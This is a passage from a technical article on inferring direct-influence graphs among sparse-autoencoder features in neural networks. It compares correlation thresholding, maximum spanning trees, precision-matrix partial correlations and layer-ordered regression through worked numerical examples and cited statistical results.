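The $(i,j)$ entry of $P^k$ is the sum, over all $k$-step paths from $i$ to $j$, of the product of the partial correlations along each path. The marginal correlation therefore combines the pair's partial correlation with contributions from every longer path between the two features, and the denominator corrects for paths that leave a feature and return to it.

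These paths are a way to do the calculation and do not trace signals through the network. They can revisit features and run from a later layer back to an earlier one. They can also include a link between two features whose only connection is a common effect, because such features generally have a nonzero partial correlation.

Suppose feature $a$ acts on $b$, $b$ acts on $c$, and both neighboring pairs have a marginal correlation of 0.9. The partial correlation is then about 0.67 for each neighboring pair and zero for $a$ and $c$. The shortest path from $a$ to $c$ contributes $0.67^2$, or about 0.45, to $N_{ac}$. Adding the paths that go back and forth brings $N_{ac}$ to 4.26 and both $N_{aa}$ and $N_{cc}$ to 5.26, so the correlation of $a$ and $c$ is $4.26/5.26 = 0.81$. Arenaza and colleagues also derive a shorter formula that counts only paths on which $i$ and $j$ appear nowhere except at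 the ends. In this example, only one path remains in the numerator, and the formula gives $0.4475/(1-0.4475) = 0.81$.

When paths are added in order of length, the series converges if the spectral radius of $P$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. The order doesn't matter if the spectral radius is still below 1 after every entry of $P$ is replaced by its absolute value. When the spectral radius of $P$ itself is 1 or more, Arenaza and colleagues rescale the matrix and add links from each feature to itself, which makes a series of this kind converge for any valid set of partial correlations. In their tests on random matrices for 100 variables, paths of up to five steps were enough for an excellent approximation.

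The expansion is pure algebra, so it holds even for activations that are far from Gaussian. For such activations, though, $p_{ij}$ captures only the linear part of the dependence between two features.

### An indirect pair can outrank a direct one

The value 0.81 is simply $0.9 \times 0.9$. If every feature has a variance of 1, then $b = 0.9a$ plus noise and $c = 0.9b$ plus noise, so the only trek between $a$ and $c$ has a weight of 0.81. Now let $c$ act weakly on a fourth feature $d$, with a correlation of 0.3:

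| Pair | Correlation | Direct influence? |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | 0.90 | Yes |
| $b$, $c$ | 0.90 | Yes |
| $a$, $c$ | 0.81 | No |
| $c$, $d$ | 0.30 | Yes |
| $b$, $d$ | 0.27 | No |
| $a$, $d$ | 0.24 | No |

A cutoff must be below 0.30 to keep the edge between $c$ and $d$, and at least 0.81 to drop the one between $a$ and $c$. No cutoff does both. At 0.5, for example, the graph is a triangle of $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $d$ on its own, so it has one false edge and lacks one true edge. The correlations are exact population values, so a larger sample would not help.

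The problem can be much worse when links are strong. In a chain where all neighboring features correlate at 0.9, two features eleven steps apart still correlate at 0.31, more than $c$ and $d$ do. Such chains are plausible in a transformer because the residual stream carries each layer's output to all later layers. SAEs trained at successive layers may therefore contain near copies of the same feature, and every pair of copies will correlate strongly.

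The correlations also don't distinguish a chain from a common cause. If $b$ acts on both $a$ and $c$ with the same strengths, the three correlations are again 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81.

No link needs to be strong for an indirect pair to come out on top. Arenaza and colleagues consider two features that have no partial correlation with each other but have a partial correlation of $p$ with each of $m$ intermediate features. The correlation of the two end features is

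$$r = \frac{mp^2}{1-mp^2}.$$

With 40 intermediates and $p = 0.1$, the correlation between the two end features is $0.4/0.6$, or 0.67, while each end feature correlates with each intermediate at only 0.28. Any cutoff low enough to keep the 80 real links therefore also keeps the false link between the end features, which appears as the strongest edge in the graph. Networks may well produce this pattern more often than long chains, because an effect between two layers can pass through many neurons and attention heads at once.

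### A direct influence with no correlation

Contributions of opposite sign can cancel, and a cancellation that hides a direct effect from an ablation can hide it from a correlation too. Let

$$b = 0.5a + \text{noise}, \qquad c = -0.4a + 0.8b + \text{noise},$$

where $a$ has a variance of 1. The direct effect of $a$ on $c$ is −0.4, and the effect through $b$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Their sum is zero, and so is the covariance of $a$ and $c$, whatever the amount of noise. Noise variances of 0.75 for $b$ and 0.52 for $c$ give every feature a variance of 1. The correlation is then 0.5 for $a$ and $b$, 0.6 for $b$ and $c$, and 0 for $a$ and $c$.

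Cutoffs below 0.5 produce a graph that runs from $a$ to $b$ to $c$, and no cutoff above zero adds the missing edge from $a$ to $c$. To detect that edge, a researcher would have to change $a$ while holding $b$ fixed.

Thresholding discards some information that the zero contains. If $a$ influenced $c$ only through $b$, the correlation between $a$ and $c$ would be $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, so a correlation of zero rules out the simple chain. It doesn't establish which structure is right, because the same three correlations would arise if $a$ and $c$ were independent and both acted on $b$. In a neural network the order of the layers can settle this, because a feature in a later layer can't act on one in an earlier layer within the same pass.

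A cutoff removes near misses too. If the direct effect is $\beta$ instead of −0.4 and the noise stays the same, the correlation of $a$ and $c$ is

$$r_{ac} = \frac{\beta+0.4}{\sqrt{(\beta+0.4)^2+1}}.$$

At a cutoff of 0.3, the edge disappears for every $\beta$ between about −0.71 and −0.09, so the direct effect can be nearly as strong as the 0.8 that links $b$ to $c$ and still leave no edge. Assuming that cancellation is unlikely in a trained network is also risky, because training adjusts all the weights together and one part could come to offset another.

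### On a tree, the ranking is enough

Thresholding fails on the chain with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, but the correlations still determine which pairs have a link. The chain is a tree, meaning a graph in which exactly one path connects any two nodes. Arenaza and colleagues show that if every path between $i$ and $j$ passes through some feature $k$, then

$$r_{ij} = r_{ik}\,r_{kj}.$$

Every intermediate feature on a tree separates its two sides in this way, so the correlation of any two features is the product of the correlations along the path between them. (If a feature on the path is a common effect of its two neighbors, the correlation is zero instead.) Each factor is below 1, so an indirect pair always correlates more weakly than each direct link on its path. It can still correlate more strongly than a direct link elsewhere in the tree, so a single cutoff can fail.

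A maximum-weight spanning tree uses this. To build one, a researcher sorts the pairs from the strongest absolute correlation to the weakest and adds each edge in turn, unless its two features are already connected. In the example, the researcher adds the edges from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, skips the edge from $a$ to $c$ because $b$ already connects them, and adds the edge from $c$ to $d$. The resulting tree connects all four features with exactly the right edges.

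The same argument works for any tree with nonzero correlations along its edges. Each link on the path between two indirectly related features is stronger than the correlation between the features themselves, so the method considers those links first. When it reaches the indirect pair, the two features are already connected, so it never adds a false edge. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Graphical Model Selection* (Anandkumar, Tan and Willsky, 2011) traces the method to a 1968 paper by Chow and Liu, who proved that finding the best-fitting tree amounts to finding a maximum-weight spanning tree.

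The method always returns a tree, even when the true graph isn't one. In the Dallas model, all three pairs of features are directly linked. A spanning tree can include only two of those links, so the method drops the one with the weakest correlation, between "Dallas" and "say Austin". The residual stream probably creates many such loops among a transformer's features.

### When a single cutoff works

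Some cutoff recovers the right graph if and only if the weakest correlation across a true edge is stronger than the strongest correlation between any other pair. Any cutoff between those two values works. This condition holds when links are weak and each feature has few neighbors, because indirect correlations then shrink quickly with distance.

Bento and Montanari (2009), in *Which graphical models are difficult to learn?*, worked out how weak the links have to be in a model of binary variables that physicists use for magnets, the Ising model. Each variable is +1 or −1, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

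$$\prod_{(i,j)\in E} e^{\theta x_i x_j},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $\theta > 0$ is the strength of every link. An edge means that two variables remain dependent when all the others are fixed. Two variables joined by an edge and connected to nothing else have a correlation of $t = \tanh\theta$. Other paths between linked variables can only raise this value, so every true edge has a correlation of at least $t$.

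For pairs without an edge, the proof is in a longer version of the work, Bento and Montanari (2011), in *On the trade-off between complexity and correlation decay in structural learning algorithms*. If no variable has more than $\Delta$ neighbors, there are at most $\Delta^{k-1}$ paths of $k$ steps between two variables, and each contributes at most $t^k$. An indirect path has at least two steps, so the correlation of a pair without an edge is at most

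$$\Delta t^2 + \Delta^2t^3 + \cdots = \frac{\Delta t^2}{1-\Delta t}.$$

This is below $t$ whenever $t < 1/(2\Delta)$, so under that condition a working cutoff exists. With four neighbors and $t = 0.1$, for example, true edges have correlations of at least 0.1 and all other pairs are at or below 0.067. The number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. (Both versions recommend a cutoff halfway between $t$ and $1/(2\Delta)$. That value is above $t$ and would drop every edge of a tree, but the bound in the proof shows that any cutoff between $\Delta t^2/(1-\Delta t)$ and $t$ works.)

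The condition is very strict for neural networks. Adding up the paths between two linked variables in the same way gives a correlation of at most $t/(1-\Delta t)$, so under the condition every correlation in the model is below $1/\Delta$. If the condition holds and any correlation is above 0.3, no variable has more than three neighbors. In the co-activation graph that Horta and colleagues drew for CIFAR-10 at a cutoff of 0.3, nodes have 92 neighbors on average. The comparison is rough, because their activations are not binary variables with equal link strengths, but it suggests that the guarantee does not come close to covering graphs of that kind.

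Thresholding can work even when links are strong. On a tree with equally strong links, true edges have a correlation of $t$ and other pairs at most $t^2$, so a cutoff halfway between them works at any strength. But for graphs in general, Bento and Montanari proved that once $\theta$ exceeds some constant divided by $\Delta$, there are graphs on which every cutoff fails with high probability, no matter how large the sample. Their construction, which resembles the chain with a weak extra edge, combines a large random graph, in which each variable has $\Delta$ neighbors, with a separate pair joined by a single edge. When the links are strong enough, distant variables in the large graph correlate more strongly than the separate pair.

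Bento and Montanari also describe the binary version of the example with many weak intermediates. Two variables that each have weak links to many others can produce almost the same covariance matrix as two variables joined by one strong edge. Telling the two graphs apart requires either a sample that grows with the number of variables or a method that combines many correlations.

Correlation thresholding works better on sparse random graphs, where short loops are rare. *High Dimensional Structure Learning of Ising Models on Sparse Random Graphs* (2010) proves that it finds the right graph given enough data, though under stricter conditions than the paper's main algorithm requires.

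### Correlations that fade with distance

A related condition for Gaussian variables is that the sum over paths in the path expansion converges in any order. *Walk-Sums and Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky, 2006) calls such models walk-summable. Walk-summability is the stricter of the two convergence conditions, that the matrix of absolute partial correlations has a spectral radius below 1. An equivalent test is to make every negative partial correlation positive and check that the result is still a possible set of partial correlations.

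Models on trees are always walk-summable, and so are models with no negative partial correlations. Models with loops and mixed signs may not be. Malioutov and colleagues give an example with four features in a loop and one diagonal link, where all the partial correlations are equal in size but one is negative. The model is valid for sizes up to 0.5, but walk-summable only up to about 0.39. Between those two values, it is valid only because positive and negative paths offset each other.

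Anandkumar and colleagues showed what walk-summability implies about distance. If $\alpha$ is the spectral radius of the matrix of absolute partial correlations, then ignoring everything more than $\gamma$ steps from either feature changes their covariance by at most

$$\alpha^\gamma\,\frac{2\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

once the features are suitably rescaled. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and five steps, the limit is about 0.06. If each feature has at most $\Delta$ neighbors, partial correlations below $1/\Delta$ are enough to guarantee walk-summability, which is the same scale as in the binary model.

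But walk-summability alone does not guarantee that thresholding works. The chain with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 is a tree and therefore walk-summable, but no cutoff recovers it. Its $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the limit on distant effects is too loose to be useful.

The guarantee that Anandkumar and colleagues prove is for a different procedure. For each pair they calculate the covariance that is left after holding a small set $S$ of other features fixed,

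$$\Sigma_{ij\mid S} = \Sigma_{ij} - \Sigma_{iS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{Sj}.$$

They repeat this for every set of features up to a chosen size, including the empty set, and keep the edge only if the smallest absolute value is above the cutoff. In the chain, holding $b$ fixed reduces the covariance of $a$ and $c$ to $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$. With sets of at most one feature, the smallest value is zero for all three indirect pairs. The smallest value for a true edge is 0.057, between $c$ and $d$ with $b$ fixed, so a cutoff of 0.05 now recovers the chain exactly.

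This procedure would still miss the edge in the cancellation example, because the covariance of $a$ and $c$ is zero with nothing held fixed. Anandkumar and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that each link is strong enough compared with the links around it. They don't need this assumption when every partial correlation is positive or zero, because then no path can offset another.

The larger obstacle for neural networks is the number of calculations, which grows as $n^{\eta+2}$ for $n$ features when up to $\eta$ others are held fixed at a time. A layer of 16,384 SAE features would take about 4 trillion calculations with one feature held fixed at a time, and about 70 quadrillion with two. Holding all the other features fixed at once requires a single matrix inversion.

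## Partial correlation and the precision matrix

Partial correlation removes the false link between $a$ and $c$ in the chain, and a researcher can calculate it for every pair of features from one inverse matrix. But it creates false links between features that act on the same later feature. In a neural network, where the order of the layers is known, a third method avoids both errors under certain assumptions.

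### Correlating what is left over

The partial correlation of two features, given a set of other features, is the correlation between their residuals. Each residual is the feature's actual activation minus the activation predicted from the set by linear regression. The residuals have no correlation with any feature in the set, because otherwise a better linear prediction would exist.

In the chain from $a$ to $b$ to $c$, every variance is 1 and neighboring features correlate at 0.9. The best linear prediction of both $a$ and $c$ from $b$ is therefore $0.9b$. The covariance of the residuals is

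$$\operatorname{cov}(a-0.9b,\;c-0.9b) = 0.81 - 0.9\times0.9 - 0.9\times0.9 + 0.81 = 0.$$

The partial correlation of $a$ and $c$ given $b$ is therefore exactly zero.

Running separate regressions for every pair would take a long time in a large graph. The precision matrix $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, contains all the answers at once. Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa (2021), in *The Dual PC Algorithm and the Role of Gaussianity for Structure Learning*, point out how closely the formula for the partial correlation given all other variables resembles the one for the marginal correlation:

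$$r_{ij} = \frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{-\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\Theta_{jj}}}.$$

To see why the second formula agrees with the definition by residuals, let $A$ be the pair $\{i,j\}$ and $R$ all the other features. Regressing the pair on the rest leaves residuals with the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_{AA} - \Sigma_{AR}\,\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{RA}.$$

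By a standard identity for inverting a matrix in blocks, this equals the inverse of $\Theta_{AA}$, the two-by-two block of the precision matrix that belongs to the pair:

$$(\Theta_{AA})^{-1} = \frac{1}{\Theta_{ii}\Theta_{jj}-\Theta_{ij}^2}\begin{pmatrix}\Theta_{jj} & -\Theta_{ij}\\ -\Theta_{ij} & \Theta_{ii}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the off-diagonal entry by the square root of the product of the two diagonal entries gives the formula. Its minus sign comes from inverting the two-by-two block.

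A cutoff on the partial correlations can recover the longer chain, in which $c$ also acts weakly on $d$, although no cutoff on the marginal correlations could. The partial correlations given all other features are 0.67 for $a$ and $b$, 0.66 for $b$ and $c$, 0.14 for $c$ and $d$, and zero for the three indirect pairs, so any cutoff between zero and 0.13 recovers the chain exactly.

Regression coefficients can also be computed from the precision matrix. Drton and Maathuis (2016), in *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling*, give the coefficient of $x_j$ in the regression of $x_i$ on all other variables as $-\Theta_{ij}/\Theta_{ii}$. In the three-feature chain, the coefficient of $b$ is 0.9 when $a$ is regressed on $b$ and $c$, but the coefficient of $a$ is only about 0.5 when $b$ is regressed on $a$ and $c$. The size of the partial correlation between $a$ and $b$ is the square root of the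 product of the two coefficients, $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5} \approx 0.67$. These coefficients need not be causal effects. The direct effect of $a$ on $b$ is 0.9, but the coefficient of $a$ in the second regression is smaller because $c$, which $b$ affects, also helps to predict $b$.

### What a zero means

For jointly Gaussian variables, a zero partial correlation means that two features are independent once the values of all the others are known. The reason is visible in the probability density, which for variables with a mean of zero is proportional to

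$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\Theta_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big).$$

If $\Theta_{ij}$ is zero, no term contains both $x_i$ and $x_j$. With the other variables fixed, the density splits into one factor for $x_i$ and another for $x_j$, so the two are independent. A Gaussian graphical model represents this as a graph with an edge between two variables only where $\Theta_{ij}$ is nonzero.

For other distributions, a zero means only that no linear dependence remains. Adding $x_j$ to a linear regression that already contains all the other features would not improve the prediction of $x_i$, but the two could still have a nonlinear relationship. For example, if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $y = x^2$, then $x$ and $y$ have zero correlation even though $x$ determines $y$.

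Partial correlation can also be nonzero when two variables are conditionally independent. Let $z$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x$ and $y$ each equal $z^2$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Given $z$, $x$ and $y$ are independent. But $z^2$ has no linear correlation with $z$, so regressing on $z$ removes nothing, and the partial correlation of $x$ and $y$ equals their marginal correlation, $2/3$.

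Arenaza and colleagues note that the correlation between two non-Gaussian variables with all others fixed may also depend on the values of the others. When it does, a single partial correlation can't fully describe the pair. For Gaussian variables, the correlation is the same whatever those values are.

### Direct effects and shared effects

Engineers and statisticians often recommend using the precision matrix to remove indirect links. In *Joint Precision Neural Networks*, for instance, Cavallo, Rey and colleagues (2026) prefer it to the covariance matrix because the covariance matrix mixes direct and indirect correlations, while the edges of the precision matrix represent direct dependencies when the data are Gaussian. This is correct about dependence, but two features can be directly dependent in this sense even when neither influences the other.

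The linear model $x = Bx + \varepsilon$ makes the difference explicit. Its covariance matrix is $(I-B)^{-1}\,\Omega\,(I-B)^{-T}$. Inverting a product inverts each factor and reverses their order, so

$$\Theta = (I-B)^T\,\Omega^{-1}\,(I-B).$$

If the remainders are uncorrelated and have variances $\omega_k$, an off-diagonal entry is

$$\Theta_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{(I-B)_{ki}\,(I-B)_{kj}}{\omega_k} = -\frac{B_{ij}}{\omega_i} - \frac{B_{ji}}{\omega_j} + \sum_{k\ne i,j}\frac{B_{ki}B_{kj}}{\omega_k}.$$

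The first two terms come from $k=i$ and $k=j$, where one of the factors is 1. At most one of them is nonzero, since two features in a network without cycles can't act on each other. The sum covers every feature $k$ that both $i$ and $j$ act on directly. An entry can therefore be nonzero because one feature acts directly on the other or because both act directly on a third.

The covariance, by contrast, is a sum over treks, which start at a common cause or at one of the two features. Inverting the covariance matrix removes the contributions of common causes and longer paths, and adds those of common effects one step away from both features.

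In the Dallas model with remainders of unit variance, "Dallas" acts on "Texas" with a strength of 0.8 and on "say Austin" with a strength of 0.3, while "Texas" acts on "say Austin" with a strength of 0.5. The precision matrix entry for "Dallas" and "Texas" is $-0.8 + 0.3\times0.5 = -0.65$, so their effects on "say Austin" offset part of the direct effect between them. The partial correlations are 0.45 for "Texas" and "say Austin", 0.44 for "Dallas" and "Texas", and 0.23 for "Dallas" and "say Austin". "Dallas" and "Texas" therefore have only the second-largest partial correlation, although the direct effect between them is the strongest.

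The entries for "say Austin" are not distorted in this way. That feature is last in the order, so it doesn't affect any other feature in the set, and its row of the precision matrix contains exactly −0.3 and −0.5.

### A false edge between two independent causes

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that

$$c = a + b + \text{noise},$$

where the noise also has a variance of 1. With the features in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, the two matrices are

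$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1\\1&2&-1\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The marginal correlation of $a$ and $b$ is zero, and each correlates with $c$ at 0.58. Thresholding the correlations at any value between 0 and 0.58 gives the correct graph, with edges from $a$ to $c$ and from $b$ to $c$. But the partial correlation of $a$ and $b$ given $c$ is $-1/\sqrt{2\times2} = -0.5$, so the precision matrix adds an edge between $a$ and $b$ even though neither influences the other.

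The edge appears because knowing $c$ makes its causes, $a$ and $b$, informative about each other. If $c$ is high and $a$ is low, then $b$ was probably high. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* warns brain researchers about this effect, which it calls "explaining away" and Berkson's paradox.

The definition of direct influence also requires holding $c$ fixed, but by intervention. $b$ does not change if a researcher overwrites $c$ and then changes $a$. A regression on $c$ uses the tokens as they are, and among tokens with the same value of $c$, a high $a$ tends to go with a low $b$. Regressing on a feature can substitute for intervening on it when the feature is a cause or a mediator, but not when it is an effect.

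The false link becomes stronger when $c$ has less noise. If the noise has variance $\omega$, the partial correlation is $-1/(1+\omega)$, or −0.91 at $\omega = 0.1$. It approaches −1 as the noise goes to zero, and a network normally adds no noise as it runs.

A feature with many inputs produces many false edges between those inputs, but each one is weaker. Suppose $c$ receives $m$ independent inputs of variance 1 with strengths of $1/\sqrt m$, plus unit noise. Each true edge then has a partial correlation of $1/\sqrt{m+1}$, and each false edge has a partial correlation of $-1/(m+1)$. With 100 inputs, there are 100 true edges at 0.10 and 4,950 false ones at −0.01, so a cutoff can easily separate them.

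Two layers of a network are harder, because their features share many effects. Suppose 100 independent features act on 100 later ones with strengths of 0.1 or −0.1, with signs chosen at random and unit noise in each later feature. Every true edge has a partial correlation of about 0.07 in absolute value. About 13% of the pairs within the earlier layer have a stronger partial correlation than that, even though no feature in that layer acts on another. If all the strengths are positive, the shared effects add up, and every pair in the earlier layer has a partial correlation of −0.5. Two earlier features that promote the same later ones, as in the "Digital" example from Ameisen and colleagues, could therefore get a strong negative edge from their shared effects alone.

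### The moral graph

The precision matrix recovers the moral graph. To construct it from the graph of direct effects, one connects every pair of features that act on the same third feature and then drops the arrowheads. The name refers to "marrying" the parents of each node.

*High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (Loh and Bühlmann, 2013) proved that $\Theta_{ij}$ is zero whenever the moral graph has no edge between $i$ and $j$. Statisticians had long known this for Gaussian variables. The proof requires the equations to be linear but not the data to be Gaussian, which matters because features that are off on most tokens are not Gaussian. If the data are not Gaussian, however, a zero in $\Theta$ does not guarantee conditional independence.

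The reverse claim, that every edge of the moral graph produces a nonzero entry, requires another assumption, because a direct effect and a shared effect can cancel. Suppose that $a$ acts on $b$ with strength 0.5, that $a$ and $b$ act on $c$ with strengths 0.5 and 1, and that all remainders have variance 1. Then $\Theta_{ab} = -0.5 + 0.5\times1 = 0$, and the edge between $a$ and $b$ disappears, although their marginal correlation is 0.45. Loh and Bühlmann assume that no such cancellation occurs, and note that an exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths are independent draws from continuous distributions. The strengths in a trained network are not independent draws, and near cancellations are possible even when they are.

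Loh and Bühlmann first estimate the moral graph, which contains every direct link if nothing cancels, and then search only among directed graphs consistent with it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning*, tested this kind of prescreening with a penalized estimate of the precision matrix. It cut the running time of the causal search method NOTEARS by 78.7%, but lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false edges, by 8.2%. They attribute most of the loss to poor estimates of the precision matrix when there are many variables.

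### Why combining the two graphs is not enough

Marginal and partial correlation produce false edges in different cases, so one option is to keep an edge only if both are nonzero. This removes the false edge in the chain, where the partial correlation is zero, and the one between $a$ and $b$ in the common-effect example, where the marginal correlation is zero. The dual PC algorithm of Giudice and colleagues begins this way. Brain researchers use a related method, combinedFC, which combines partial correlation, marginal correlation and multiple regression. *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex* reports that combinedFC improved precision in simulated networks.

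But two features can share both a cause and an effect. Let $z$ have a variance of 1, and let

$$a = z + \text{noise}, \qquad b = z + \text{noise}, \qquad c = a + b + \text{noise},$$

with separate unit noise in each equation. The marginal correlation of $a$ and $b$ is 0.5, because of $z$. Their partial correlation given $z$ and $c$ is −0.5, because of $c$. Both are far from zero, yet neither feature acts on the other. Only regressing on $z$ and leaving out $c$ gives the correct answer of zero. Features in one layer of a network usually share both inputs and effects, so this situation should be common. It is also why *Identification of Effective Connectivity Subregions* (2019) warns that correlation and partial correlation can both produce false connections even with unlimited data.

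The dual PC algorithm handles such cases by also testing smaller sets of neighbors. In general, though, correlations alone can't determine which features to hold fixed. In the earlier example of two paths that cancel, the partial correlation of $a$ and $c$ given $b$ is −0.43, so the precision matrix reveals the edge that every cutoff misses. If $a$ and $c$ were instead independent causes of $b$, the marginal and partial correlations would all be the same, but the edge would be false. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether $b$ comes before $c$.

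### Regression along the layer order

In most sciences, researchers don't know the order of the variables in advance. Loh and Bühlmann call such knowledge "quite unrealistic in practice", apart from special cases. A feed-forward network is one of those cases, because anyone with the model can read the order from its architecture. Knowing the order lets a researcher regress each feature on earlier features only.

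Since a feature can act only on later layers within one pass, all the direct causes of feature $j$ in the chosen set are among the features of earlier layers, which we can call $P$. In the linear model,

$$x_j = B_{jP}\,x_P + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $B_{jP}$ is the row of direct effects of the earlier features on $j$. $P$ has to include all earlier layers and not just the previous one, because of the residual stream.

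The remainder $\varepsilon_j$ is uncorrelated with everything in $P$. Each earlier feature is a weighted sum of its own remainder and those of features before it, and the model assumes that different remainders are uncorrelated. Multiplying the equation by $x_P^T$ and averaging over tokens therefore eliminates $\varepsilon_j$ and leaves $\Sigma_{jP} = B_{jP}\Sigma_{PP}$. If $\Sigma_{PP}$ has an inverse, then

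$$B_{jP} = \Sigma_{jP}\,\Sigma_{PP}^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the formula for ordinary linear regression coefficients, so if the covariances are exact, regressing each feature on the earlier ones gives the exact direct effects.

For "say Austin", the earlier features are "Dallas" and "Texas". "Dallas" has a variance of 1, "Texas" has a variance of 1.64, and their covariance is 0.8. Their covariances with "say Austin" are 0.7 and 1.06. The determinant of $\Sigma_{PP}$ is $1.64-0.64 = 1$, so the coefficients are

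$$1.64\times0.7 - 0.8\times1.06 = 0.3, \qquad 1.06 - 0.8\times0.7 = 0.5.$$

The regression of "Texas" on "Dallas" gives 0.8, without the distortion in the precision matrix, because the regression does not include "say Austin".

This method amounts to cutting off the network just after the feature of interest. "Say Austin" had the correct entries in the precision matrix because nothing came after it, and leaving out later layers puts every feature in that position. Each coefficient also has a direction, from the earlier feature to the later one, and predicts how much the later one changes per unit change in the earlier one. A researcher can compare this prediction with the result of an intervention, whereas a partial correlation can't be compared this way without knowing the variances.

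The following table compares the methods on the worked examples, using exact covariances. Where the order of $a$ and $b$ isn't already fixed, we assume $a$ comes from an earlier layer.

| Example | Pair | Direct effect | Marginal correlation | Partial correlation given all others | Coefficient from earlier features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with correlations of 0.9 | $a$, $c$ | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
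| Common effect | $a$, $b$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shared cause and shared effect | $a$, $b$ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Two paths that cancel | $a$, $c$ | −0.4 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.4 |
| Direct effect that cancels with a shared effect | $a$, $b$ | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |

Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, developed this approach for variables with a known order, such as measurements over time. They show that the problem splits into a separate regression for each variable, and these regressions can run in parallel. With their penalized regression, the total computation grows with the number of samples times the square of the number of variables, the same rate as calculating the covariance matrix. They also find that the method works on non-Gaussian data when the relationships are linear.

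The regression should exclude other features from the same layer as the one being predicted. If the remainders of these same-layer features are uncorrelated, including them does no harm, since their coefficients are zero. But if the features share an input that is missing from the set, each helps to predict the other, and including them also changes the coefficients of the earlier features.

### What the regression assumes

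The regression must include every earlier feature that acts on both the outcome and another feature in the regression. If "Dallas" is missing, the regression of "say Austin" on "Texas" gives $1.06/1.64 = 0.65$ instead of 0.5, because it attributes part of the effect of "Dallas" to "Texas". Leaving out a mediator such as "Texas" is less serious, because the coefficient of "Dallas" is still its correct direct effect relative to the smaller set of features.

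This requirement is hard to meet in a transformer because some relevant features are at earlier token positions, and a regression that uses only the current token's activations leaves them out.

The earlier features must also not be collinear, meaning that none of them is an exact linear combination of the others. If two features always have the same activation, the data don't determine how to divide an effect between them. Effects of 0.5 and 0, 0.25 and 0.25, or 10 and −9.5 all give the same predictions. In this case $\Sigma_{PP}$ has no inverse, and the precision matrix doesn't exist either. Near copies of a feature, whether in one layer or in successive layers, come close to this case.

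Finally, the relationship must be linear. Suppose a later feature is $y = \max(0,x)$, where $x$ is symmetric around zero. A small change in $x$ changes $y$ by the same amount when $x$ is positive and not at all when $x$ is negative. The regression coefficient is 0.5, the average of these two effects, so it doesn't give the correct effect for any input.

SAEs add a selection step that causes a similar problem. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained the sparse features of each layer to predict those of the next in eight language models. They summarize the links between neighboring layers with virtual weights, but describe these as potential linear coupling rather than an exact causal contribution, because virtual weights do not account for which features the TopK rule selects on a given input. A regression coefficient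 does reflect that selection, but only as an average over the sampled tokens, so it can change with the text even when the network's weights stay the same.

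## Estimating the graph from finite data

The results so far used exact covariances. In practice, researchers have only the sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, computed from $L$ tokens, and its errors can create false edges and hide true ones. The graphical lasso and the nodewise lasso reduce these errors by penalizing nonzero edge weights. Both estimate the graph of the precision matrix, so even a perfect estimate would connect features that share an effect but do not directly influence each other.

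### Why inverting the sample covariance is not enough

If there are at least as many features as tokens, $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse. After subtracting the means, the data vary in at most $L-1$ directions, so some weighted combination of the features has zero sample variance, and inverting the matrix would require dividing by zero. Atchadé, Mazumder and Chen (2015), in *Scalable Algorithms for Regularized Precision Matrices via Stochastic Optimization*, add that the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ can behave poorly as an estimate even when it exists.

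Partial correlations are noisier than marginal ones. For Gaussian data, a partial correlation given $k$ other features is as noisy as an ordinary correlation from $k$ fewer tokens. With 1,000 features and 1,100 tokens, a partial correlation given the other 998 features is as noisy as an ordinary correlation from 102 tokens. Its standard error near zero is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary correlation from all 1,100. scikit-learn's *Sparse inverse covariance estimation* demonstrates the problem with 20 strongly correlated variables and 60 samples, where the sample covariance matrix can be inverted but its inverse is very far from the true precision matrix.

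Researchers who study language models can often collect enough tokens to avoid this. Deng and Jin recorded 16,384 features over a million tokens, and at that size the same rule increases the standard error by less than 1%. However, neighboring tokens in a text are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of tokens.

Near copies of a feature make its direct effect harder to estimate. Suppose $a$ has a direct effect of 0.5 on $c$, all variances are 1, and $a'$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $a$ but no effect on $c$. The correlations with $c$ are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.495 for $a'$, and regressing $c$ on both gives the correct coefficients of 0.5 and 0. If only the sample correlation of $a'$ and $c$ is off, at 0.505 instead of 0.495, the coefficients become 0.003 and 0.503, so the regression assigns nearly the whole effect to the wrong feature. With 150 independent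 tokens, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.5, seven times what it would be if $a$ and $a'$ were uncorrelated.

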